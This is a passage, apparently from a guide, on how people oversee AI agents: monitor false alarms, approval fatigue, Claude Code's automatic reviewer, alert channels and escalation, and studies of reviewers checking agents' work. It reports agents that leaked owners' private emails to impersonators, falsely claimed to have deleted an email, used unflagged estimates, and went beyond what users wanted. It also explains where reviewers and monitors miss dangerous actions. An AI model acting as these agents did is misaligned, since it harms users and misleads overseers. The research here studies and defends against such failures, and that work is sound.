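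The best order for answering questions depends on all the questions together. In this example, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer in its records. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10% chance of finding the answer. Task C is the least urgent, and only the person can answer its question.

| Unresolved tasks | Total cost if the person answers A first | Total cost if the person answers B first |
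|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

With only tasks A and B, the person should start with A. When task C is added, it is better for the person to answer B while A's agent searches, because that search will probably succeed and leave the person free for C. An agent with information about only its own task cannot work this out, so a shared program has to receive every question and choose among them.

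Wang, Liu and Wang propose a method that estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other. In 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible. Its cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three simple rules, which included "always ask" and "search once, then ask". It was also lower than that of a version in which each agent ignored the others, by 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48.

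In a test with language-model agents and a scripted manager, the saving over that version was 11.2% when the manager was rarely available and searching was expensive, but 2% or less when the manager was always available. Each setting had only ten groups of tasks, and the savings varied widely between groups. The method also assumes that every answer is correct and that an agent never proceeds on a guess. Real agents often do guess, so the method is more useful for ordering questions than for deciding whether to ask them.

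### False alarms

Even an accurate monitor sends mostly false alarms when real problems are rare. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 5 need a person's attention. A monitor that catches 90% of those 5 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would send about 54 alerts, and about 50 of them would be false.

| | Actions | Share flagged | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need attention | 5 | 90% | 4.5 |
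| Do not need attention | 995 | 5% | 49.75 |
| Total | 1,000 | | about 54 |

If five of an agent's 1,000 actions are problems, and a monitor catches 90% of the problems but also flags 5% of the 995 harmless actions, it will raise about 54 alerts on average. Only 4.5 of them, or 8%, will be real. Catching all five problems would raise that share to just 9%, because nearly all the alerts come from harmless actions. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.5%, while still catching 90% of the problems, would raise it to 47%.

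An 8% chance of a real problem can justify an interruption. With the shares used earlier, such an alert is worth about $100 if the possible loss is $2,000, and about $5 if the possible loss is $100. But this calculation assumes the person reads the fiftieth alert as carefully as the first.

In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic's automatic reviewer decides in place of a person whether to allow or block an action. Its quick first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions, and a slower second check of the flagged actions reduced that to 0.4%. If 5 in every 1,000 actions were dangerous, the first check alone would flag 89 actions, 5% of them dangerous. The two checks together would flag 8, half of them dangerous.

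The second check also let more dangerous actions through. Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the share it missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

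### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means that people pay less attention to decision requests as the number of requests grows. Claude Code originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic earlier reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If only 5 in 1,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, compared with 3% of permission requests. People may read plans more carefully, but they also have more reasons to reject a plan, such as preferring a different approach.

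Stronger evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 hired testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

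The decline fits approval fatigue, but most of the failures had another cause, since testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. They were working in a test environment, so they had less to lose than someone protecting their own files. Anthropic also ran the comparison to support a change to its own product. Still, the result makes it hard to treat a click on "approve" as evidence that the person checked the action.

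Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to examine whether asking less often could be safer. He labelled 125 actions by a coding agent, most of them deliberately difficult, as safe, needing approval or forbidden. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and every action above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews was

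$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - K)\bigr)$$

where *K* is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to that number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one until it reaches 20%. Turan varied the share of actions sent for review and counted the dangerous ones that got through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when reviewing everything |
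|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety peaked below full review in every case. Dangerous actions went ahead unseen when the reviewer saw too few, and a tired reviewer let them through when there were too many to check. No people took part, and as Turan acknowledges, the peak follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire. The percentages depend on the difficult set of actions and on the invented fatigue curve, so they don't justify setting a real system to 64%. Anthropic's testers did get worse as requests accumulated, which supports the curve's general shape, but they also did badly from the start, whereas the simulated reviewer begins without errors.

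Anthropic responded by making auto mode the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### How people supervise Claude Code

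Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines what people do when they let an agent work and step in only if something goes wrong, which the approval experiment doesn't show. It covers Claude Code sessions and nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. For privacy reasons, Claude rather than a person classified the records.

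The study measures turns, which run from when Claude starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user stops it. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed. The 99.9th percentile then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

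Experienced users gave Claude more freedom but also stopped it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. New users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%.

Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reasons for each kind of stop were:

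| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or explain technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
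| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

About half of Claude's stops were to offer choices or clarify requests, which A2H would class as ambiguity, and only 11% were to get approval. The study did not test whether these were the right moments to stop, and Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary.

Anthropic interprets the results as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work, watch, and step in when necessary. Fewer interventions can also mean that the agent needs less help. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

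The same figures could also mean that people oversee an agent less carefully as they get used to it. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasised that experienced users gave Claude more freedom but did not intervene much more often. The share of sessions without manual approval rose by more than 20 percentage points, while the share of turns that people interrupted rose by only four. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more interruptions even if nobody watched more closely. Among agents built by other companies, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are harder to spot.

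The reasons for interrupting fit both readings. Someone who corrects a technical detail must have been following the work, but someone who stops Claude because it is slow may only have noticed the delay. An interruption rate also can't measure how many turns needed an interruption but didn't get one. To measure that, researchers would have to plant faults in long, unattended runs and count how many users stepped in before the faults caused damage, much as Anthropic did with permission requests. Until then, the evidence for active monitoring is weaker than the evidence that people approve requests without checking them.

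In the same study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions by other companies' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If an agent asked for approval only before irreversible actions, and recognised them in time, it might need to send about 8 requests per 1,000 actions.

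## Choosing between email, chat, issue trackers and dashboards

In the database example, paging the engineer saved 45% of the old copies, while an email with the same wording saved none. An accurate warning sent at the right time can still fail if nobody is watching the channel it arrives in. Whoever sets up an agent therefore has to decide where each kind of message should go.

### How the channels compare

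The table gives typical values, which vary with people's settings and habits.

| Channel | How soon people notice | Confirms receipt | Who else sees it | Easy to find later | Can the reader act from it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Minutes to a day | Rarely | Other recipients | Yes, by search | By reply or link |
| Page | Minutes, even at night | Yes, by acknowledgement | At first, only the person on duty | In the paging system's history | Can acknowledge it, sometimes more |
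| Ordinary phone notification | Minutes, if awake | No | Anyone who can see the screen | Often not, once dismissed | Sometimes, with a button |
| Team chat | Minutes in working hours | Informally, by reply or emoji | Everyone in the channel | For a few days, then only by search | Often, with buttons |
| Comment on an issue or pull request | Hours to days | Rarely | Everyone with access, possibly the public | Yes, beside the work | Yes, can reply or reject the change |
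| Dashboard | When someone looks | No | Everyone with access | Current state yes, past states often not | Often, with controls |
| Digest | After the set time | Rarely | Other recipients | Yes, if it comes by email | By link |

A channel's settings can matter as much as the choice of channel. Slack, a team chat service, can notify someone's phone as soon as a message arrives, once they stop using their computer, or after a further delay. It bundles email notifications to inactive users and sends them every 15 minutes or every hour. If people have 40 minutes to respond to a warning, someone who relies on the hourly emails could receive it too late.

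An agent can also send a message on time to a place its reader seldom checks. OpenAgents' *Inbox* (2026), a product announcement, gives the example of an agent that checks the news at 8 every morning and posts its findings in a thread the user might not open until Tuesday. The company responded by creating a separate panel for messages from agents. Users then have one place to check instead of many, although they still have to open the panel to see new messages.

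Most channels can't show that anyone has taken charge of a problem. A read receipt shows only that someone opened the email. In a chat channel with twenty members, each person may assume that someone else is dealing with the problem.

A wide audience is useful when several people depend on the same work, but colleagues may not welcome requests from someone else's agent. When OpenAI staff connected ChatGPT to Slack, people disliked it when a coworker's ChatGPT asked them for help, even with work they would happily have done for the coworker, according to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (quoted in Willison, 2026). This is one executive's impression of one company. An agent can avoid the problem by asking its own user, who can then ask the colleague.

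People are slow to notice comments on pull requests and issues (entries in a project's list of tasks and faults), but the comments make a good record, because someone who opens the change a year later finds the explanation beside it. Dashboards often keep a poor record, because new readings replace old ones. An engineer who looks at 08:30 may see a green light and never learn of a fault that came and went at 02:00.

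Chat is convenient for quick decisions. Okta's *Configure settings for Slack*, a guide to software that controls staff access to company systems, explains that users can approve some access requests directly from Slack, an option that is on by default once a company enables the Slack connection. But an approval button lets someone approve a request without opening the evidence. For an irreversible step, a link to the full request is safer than a button in the chat.

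These differences suggest a usual channel for each kind of report.

| Report | Usual channel | When to use another |
|---|---|---|
| Final summary | Email, or a pull request comment for code | Chat, if a colleague is waiting for the result |
| Progress update | Dashboard | Email, if a delay affects someone's plans |
| Decision request | Direct chat message or email, with the deadline first | Page, if the deadline comes before the person will next look |
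| Alert | Page | Chat, if the person responsible is at work and watching it |
| Digest | Email at a set time | Dashboard, if readers already check one daily |

A digest needs an order as well as a delivery time. Adobe's *Notifications Agent* gives the example of a tool that summarizes 47 notifications as two approvals due by Friday, three datasets with conflicts, and a remainder that needs no action. The digest should also link to the full list, in case an urgent item ends up in the remainder.

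An important message often needs two channels. A page can wake the engineer with one line and a link to an issue, which holds the evidence and a record of what people do about it. If every notice links to the same issue, people who heard through different channels will work from the same facts.

### Getting an alert to someone who will act

Paging systems use several mechanisms to get alerts to someone who will respond. One is a severity level, which determines the channel. A simple scheme has three levels: page someone now, message the team in working hours, or hold the alert for the digest. People can use the rule for interrupting to help set the boundaries between levels in advance.

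Each alert needs a named owner, usually the person on duty. If the owner doesn't acknowledge it within a set time, the system escalates by contacting the next person on a list. The system also groups repeats, so that a fault which recurs every five minutes produces one alert with a record of each recurrence instead of a dozen separate alerts. Similarly, Codex Security Cloud, which scans code for security problems, removes duplicate findings and proposes fixes for review, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

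Suppose that in the database example the first engineer on duty is asleep with the phone on silent.

| Time | What happens | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 02:05 | The monitoring program finds that the new database is too small while a deletion is running, and a rule gives this combination the highest severity | Severity level |
| 02:06 | The first engineer's phone receives a page | Named owner |
| 02:10 | The program finds the same mismatch and adds it to the open alert | Grouping |
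| 02:11 | Five minutes have passed without a response, so the system pages a second engineer | Escalation |
| 02:14 | The second engineer accepts the alert and the paging stops | Acknowledgement |
| 02:20 | The engineer understands the problem | |
| 02:24 | The engineer stops the deletion, with 40% of the old copies left | |

Each escalation uses up part of the intervention window. If the system waits τ minutes before trying each new person on the list and the *k*-th person responds, escalation adds (*k* − 1) × τ minutes to the total delay. Without escalation, the steps in this example take 5 + 1 + 3 + 6 + 4 = 19 minutes, which leaves 21 of the 40 minutes for waiting. With a five-minute wait, even the fifth person could stop the deletion at 02:39, just before the last table is deleted. With a 15-minute wait, the second person would stop it at 02:34 and save 15% of the data, but the third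 would be too late. With a 30-minute wait, even the second person would be too late.

If an unanswered alert escalates after only a few minutes, a first engineer who needs seven minutes to get to a laptop will often wake a colleague unnecessarily. The wait before escalating should therefore depend on how quickly the harm grows. A team can wait five minutes for a running deletion and an hour for a failed report.

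If a fault is still there a set time after someone acknowledges the alert, the system should resume paging, because that person may have responded half asleep and drifted off again. It should also send a new page when a second, worse fault is grouped into an alert that someone has already acknowledged.

Some teams may have agents respond to alerts first. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a proposal for this by the software engineer Boris Tane, in which agents would fix what they could and page a person only when they met something new, with the evidence already assembled. This would spare people many needless pages. Hochstein expects it to work in many cases but worries that agents could make a fault worse while trying to repair it. People would then join late and have to separate the original fault from the effects of the agents' changes, perhaps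 while the agents were still making more.

This is a prediction, but it identifies a weakness in the plan, which relies on the agent to recognise that it is stuck. Agents are overconfident about their own work, so a fixed limit is a safer trigger. The paging system could call a person after ten minutes or two failed repairs, even if the agent doesn't think it is stuck. The alert should list each attempted repair and its time, and the person should be able to suspend the agent's access before starting work.

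### Telling silence from success

When a monitoring program sends no alerts, users can't tell from silence alone whether it has found no faults or has crashed. OpenClaw, open-source software for running personal agents, has this problem. By default, it prompts the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist and raise anything that needs attention. If nothing does, the agent replies with a set phrase, which the software hides from the user.

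For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran OpenClaw agents in a laboratory for two weeks. These check-ins and other scheduled jobs often failed to start. Before an update partway through the study fixed some of the faults, people often had to notice a failure and restart the job themselves, and a user who heard nothing could not tell whether the agent had found nothing or had never looked.

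The usual remedy is a regular "still running" signal to another program, which raises an alert when the signal stops. People don't see the signal itself, so it adds nothing to their inboxes. The receiving program should run on a different machine, or one power failure could stop both.

The interval between signals determines how soon anyone learns of a failure. If a job sends a signal every five minutes and the receiver raises an alert when two in a row are missing, the alert will come five to ten minutes after a crash. With OpenClaw's 30-minute interval and the same rule, the alert would come 30 to 60 minutes after a crash, which could use up the whole window in the database example. Alerting after a single missing signal is faster but produces more false alarms, because a brief network fault can delay one signal.

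An agent can also keep sending signals on time while making no progress, for example by retrying the same failed command all night. The signal should include a measure of progress, such as "140 of 214 tables copied", so that the receiver can raise an alert if the number hasn't changed for 20 minutes. If the task has no natural count, the signal can include the time of the last completed step. When the job finishes, the agent should send a separate "finished" message so that the receiver stops expecting signals.

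### What products send and what users must switch on

OpenAI launched its always-on agents, called dots, in September 2026. A dot has its own cloud computer and browser, works on its user's goals between conversations, and brings results back for review. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that users can reach a dot through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams, and that it asks for approval before sensitive actions. Access for large organisations is off by default.

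Since late October, OpenAI has been rolling out texting with dots to Pro subscribers in the United States, who have to turn it on by selecting Texting in the dot's profile. The dot then texts them, without being asked, with updates that may be relevant to them. Subscribers who skip this step won't receive texts, even if they expect an always-on agent to text them about a problem.

ChatGPT can also run tasks on a schedule, such as checking a mailbox every hour for news of a parcel. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, users can choose push notifications, email or both. Push notifications need permission from the browser or phone, and to get them on a phone, the user has to create the task in the mobile app. A person who once clicked "Not now" on a permission request may therefore get no push notification even when the task runs.

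A scheduled task that needs approval, for example to send a message or change outside data, pauses until the user reviews the request. If an event-triggered task stops responding, OpenAI advises checking the Scheduled page for a pause or a pending approval. So silence may mean that nothing has happened or that the task is waiting for an answer. Important tasks should send a short result on every run, even when there is no news.

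How often a task runs also limits how soon it can warn anyone. OpenAI lets recurring tasks run at most once a day for free users and once an hour on paid plans. If a problem can begin at any time and has a 40-minute window, an hourly check misses that window a third of the time. Some paid plans offer tasks that start when an event occurs, such as a new email or activity on a pull request. These avoid the wait for the next check, but OpenAI limits them to 30 runs an hour and may group several events together.

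Notification defaults differ between companies and even within one product. Optimizely, a marketing software company, turns on notifications for any agent that a user owns in its Opal product. They appear inside Opal, but email requires extra setup, so a user who closes Opal on Friday may not see a failure until Monday. When a user connects a bank account, ChatGPT may create a weekly finances update that the user didn't ask for. The only reliable way to learn what a product sends is to cause a harmless failure, for example by assigning a task that needs a missing file, and see what arrives and where.

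### Batches and short waits

Delivering messages in batches at set times can make people feel better than delivering them immediately or not at all. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019), Fitz and colleagues had 237 people receive their phone notifications as usual, in batches or not at all for two weeks. Those who received three batches a day reported better moods and felt more attentive, productive and in control of their phones than those notified as usual. People who received no notifications gained few of these benefits and were more anxious about missing something.

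The results support sending routine reports in a digest, since people seem to do better when they know that messages will come and when. They give weaker support for delaying anything important, because the benefits were mostly self-reported and few ordinary phone notifications concern harm that somebody could still prevent. If batches go out at 09:00, 13:00 and 17:00, a message that just misses the last one waits 16 hours.

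Many agent tasks last only a few minutes, and people can have trouble both watching them and doing other work in the meantime. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of agents at a large technology company. The users could not predict how long a run would last, and one said it could take anywhere from five seconds to an hour. Ten often watched the agent for mistakes, and one of them stopped a run after noticing that the agent was looking in the wrong folder. But most found the agent's running record hard to follow, and one often missed the end of a run despite watching for it. Eleven switched to other work while they waited and could get absorbed in it for longer than they intended.

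The researchers then built Sidecar, a second chat beside the agent's own. It reads the agent's work as it happens and lists decisions the user may want to review, but it cannot change the work. Sixteen people used an agent to build a web application and make a video, with and without Sidecar. With Sidecar, they spent less time away from the task and felt less distracted. It also helped them notice choices that their instructions had left open. However, they reported a higher mental workload, partly because they had to work out how Sidecar's suggestions related to the agent's work.

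The study compared Sidecar with no support, so it can't show whether Sidecar is better than a simple sound when the agent finishes or needs an answer. In interviews, people wanted help that stayed in the background until they chose to use it, and they disliked the idea of pop-ups. This suggests that a progress display should work the same way.

Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Calm Agent*, apply a similar idea to tasks that run beside a person's main work. They argue that a task may last for hours while its user gives it only a few seconds at a time, so the user should be able to leave it and return without rereading a conversation. They describe three reasons to return:

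- **Delegate:** set or change the goal in words.
- **Adjust:** use an existing control, such as a pause button.
- **Check:** see whether the task is running, waiting for input or finished.

The prototype Orvlet shows each task as a small label at the edge of the screen. The label fades after three seconds if nothing needs attention. If the agent has a question, the question appears at the edge without moving the cursor away from the user's document, and stays until the user reads or dismisses it.

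Jin and colleagues did not test Orvlet with users, and their examples, such as background music, world clocks and share prices, carry little risk. A faded label is suitable for a playlist, but someone away from the computer would miss one asking whether to delete a database. They recognise that grouping requests can delay an urgent one, and that a person who ignores a notification may not want fewer of them. Software that treats ignored messages as unwanted could stop sending important ones.

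### What to keep out of a message

The most noticeable channels are often the least private. People near a phone may be able to read its lock screen, and anyone can read a comment on a public issue. Deleting the comment doesn't recall the copies already emailed to people who follow the issue. Agents should keep passwords, customers' names, health and financial details, and descriptions of unfixed security weaknesses out of both lock-screen notifications and public comments.

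OpenAI warns that the title of a shared ChatGPT task may appear in link previews, and advises users to keep account numbers and other sensitive details out of titles and instructions. Messages may also pass through other companies. For example, texts from a dot go through Linq, an outside messaging provider that OpenAI says it has tested extensively for security weaknesses.

A vague notice wastes time because the reader can't tell whether to get out of bed. For the database, the lock screen could read "Urgent: data loss in progress on job 214. Stop it before 02:40." This gives the severity, deadline and job number but no customer data, and the engineer can sign in to see the rest.

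Another risk of a channel that accepts replies is that people other than the owner may use it to ask the agent for information. In the laboratory study by Shapira and colleagues, each agent had an email account, access to the chat service Discord, and an owner who controlled it. Twenty researchers tried to find weaknesses, often by posing as someone with a legitimate request.

One researcher told an agent that an email had gone missing and that time was running out. The agent sent him the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the contents, it also sent the text of nine unrelated emails. Another agent refused a direct request for the Social Security number in an email, but when the researcher asked for the whole email, the agent sent it without redacting the number, bank details or medical information.

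The agents also disclosed information that nobody had asked for. One revealed its owner's private email address while refusing to arrange a meeting with the owner. Another agreed to keep a secret for someone who was not its owner, then claimed to have deleted the email containing it, although its owner could still see the email in the online mailbox. The next day, when the owner asked for a public post about the previous day's events, the agent revealed on a social network for agents that the secret existed.

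The researchers set out to show that such failures were possible, so the study doesn't show how often they happen. The agents used models from early 2026 and had few restrictions. But the second agent's mistake shows that refusing suspicious questions isn't enough, since the request for the whole email sounded harmless. Software should check what an agent is about to send and whether the recipient may see it, identifying the recipient by a verified account instead of the name on the message.

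Restricting who can write to the agent removes some of these risks. A dot's text channel connects only the dot and its user, so a stranger cannot use it to ask for the user's emails. In a shared Slack channel, everyone can read what the agent tells its owner, so the agent can post "Finished, details sent to the owner" there and send the details privately.

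## What people notice when they read agents' reports

A report can be accurate and arrive in time but still lead its reader to the wrong conclusion. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how readers reach their conclusions by asking people to check the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. They ran three studies with 12 people each. All the participants worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents, so they were probably better prepared than most users.

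### Errors in a long list of steps

In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI's normal display, which shows the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a final answer. They ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. The tasks were to add a Hawaiian pizza to an online basket, save every tuna appetizer on a recipe site to a file, and work out how much a family of four would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes.

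The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and used an estimate. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

The estimate was easy to miss because it looked like any other step in a long list and led to a believable total. Many participants looked at the final answer first and examined the steps only if something seemed wrong, and a saving that is $20 too high doesn't seem wrong. In most of the failed recipe attempts, the agent had not scrolled down to the appetizer section. A list of actions doesn't show what the agent didn't do, so readers have to think of the missing step themselves.

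Some people saw a problem and did nothing about it. One participant noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, but said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

### Shorter displays

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays and prepared them by hand. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, used the displays to judge answers the agent had already produced.

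- **Flowchart:** boxes and arrows show the agent's main actions in order.
- **Citation:** a short written justification links to screenshots.
- **Specification:** a checklist shows which requirements the answer meets, followed by the assumptions the agent made.

| Display | Accuracy when the agent was wrong | Accuracy when the agent was right | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
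| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with its own three tasks, so easier tasks may explain some of the difference. But the order fits the reasons participants gave. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process was reasonable, and one wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did". A flowchart encourages this mistake because it can show that an agent took sensible steps, such as opening the aquarium's site, looking up the prices and adding them, without showing that one of the prices was a guess. Screenshots could also reassure people who had not looked at all of them.

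Hiding the agent's process causes other problems, because people also used it to find errors. One participant caught a wrong answer by noticing that the agent had never applied one of the criteria. With the Specification display, some people lost track of how the agent had reached its answer. Participants went back to the full list of steps eight times with Specification, four times with Flowchart and twice with Citation. These returns may help explain why participants took longer with Specification and got better results.

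### A faster display and misplaced confidence

The third study tested a new display that linked the checklist and assumptions to the full list of steps. A green check mark meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant the result was unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with a version of the original. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web.

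The counts in the table follow from the published percentages and averages. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
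| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants caught errors about 15% faster with the new display, but they didn't catch more of them. They also made two more correct judgements, both about right answers, because with the original display they had rejected a right answer on two occasions.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one. With the new display, the two groups were about equally sure, so a manager who asked how confident they were would have learned almost nothing about whether the answer was right.

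Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the check marks may be partly to blame, but they did not test this. They based the marks on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green mark. Participants also tended to check whatever was easiest to verify, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere.

These results are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. The margin of error for time saved includes no saving, and the margin for misplaced confidence runs from almost no effect to a very large one. Many participants also used the web to do the task themselves, which could have hidden a real difference between the displays. People with less time would probably depend more on what the display showed them.

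### How developers check finished work

Developers also rely on signs that an agent's work is sound. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 regular users of coding agents, 12 of them at one technology company. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they reviewed the result, many treated the agent's plan as a description of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or looked over the changes for anything odd. In unfamiliar areas they tended to trust the agent. One had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that they all "looked legit".

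Reading an agent's plan is a poor substitute for checking its work when the agent departs from the plan, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found agents often do. But the developers interviewed mostly gave agents small tasks, for which a quick look may be enough. Some were much stricter, including one who approved every line because colleagues made decisions that depended on knowing exactly how the code worked. Interviews can't show how many errors developers miss when they take shortcuts.

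Attention can fall even during a short task. For *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four software engineers use an agent to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. The engineers put the most effort into planning. Once the agent started producing code and text, two of them looked around the room until it needed them, and another made the remark that became the paper's title. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script had, and only two could explain what the first one did. A careful reviewer might forget the number of functions, but someone who can't explain the first one probably hasn't reviewed the code.

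Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured missed errors directly. They gave 36 programmers six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the checks supplied with the task. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

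Most of them did try to check the code, as the number of cases that reached each stage shows.

| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Tasks with a hidden defect | 71 |
| Participant made at least one extra check | 65 |
| Participant checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check. The biggest loss came between the second and third stages, where people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the example would not necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, participants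 had evidence of the defect but did not recognise it.

Detection ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect, so 39% is not a general rate for human reviewers. More generally, "I checked it" gives little information unless the person can also say what the check could have found.

### Seeing a problem and correcting it

Designers can also try to reduce the number of errors people have to catch. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents operating live websites. They compared four strategies that differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person stayed involved. The strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than how well they could correct them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people did not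 become correspondingly better at stepping in once a problem was visible.

Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they realised a risky moment needed their judgement. A stop button is little use to someone who thinks the agent is doing routine work, so the better message about the customer database called the last step "deletion" rather than "cleanup".

The evidence needed to point out such moments often exists. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The analysis covered runs already known to have failed, so spotting the same evidence during the work would be harder. Still, software that found even some of these contradictions could put them at the top of a report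 instead of leaving them deep in the log.

### The argument that agents wear down oversight

Better displays may not be enough if people gradually lose the ability to use them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. When a machine takes over routine work, people become its supervisors and lose the practice they would need to step in. They are then least prepared when the machine fails and they are needed most.

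Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents in three steps. First, agents produce more material than people can review, so people skim it and approve it. Second, people who delegate a task stop practising it and become worse at judging the result. Third, developers may treat approvals as a sign of good work and train models on them. This training would favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would weaken oversight further. The evidence for these steps varies.

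| Step | Evidence from agents | Evidence from other technology |
|---|---|---|
| People check less closely | Interviews, short observations and tests of approval requests | Decades of research on people who monitor reliable automation |
| People lose skills they stop using | Mainly users' own accounts | An observational study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies |
| Weak approvals distort training | No direct test | Research on chatbots that flatter their users |

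The first step has good support, and the third is a plausible prediction. The second matters most to the argument, but the studies of agents described here used single sessions or interviews, so they can't show a skill declining over months. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people who wrote essays with a chatbot had weaker brain connectivity, but that is weak evidence of whether they could catch an agent's mistake.

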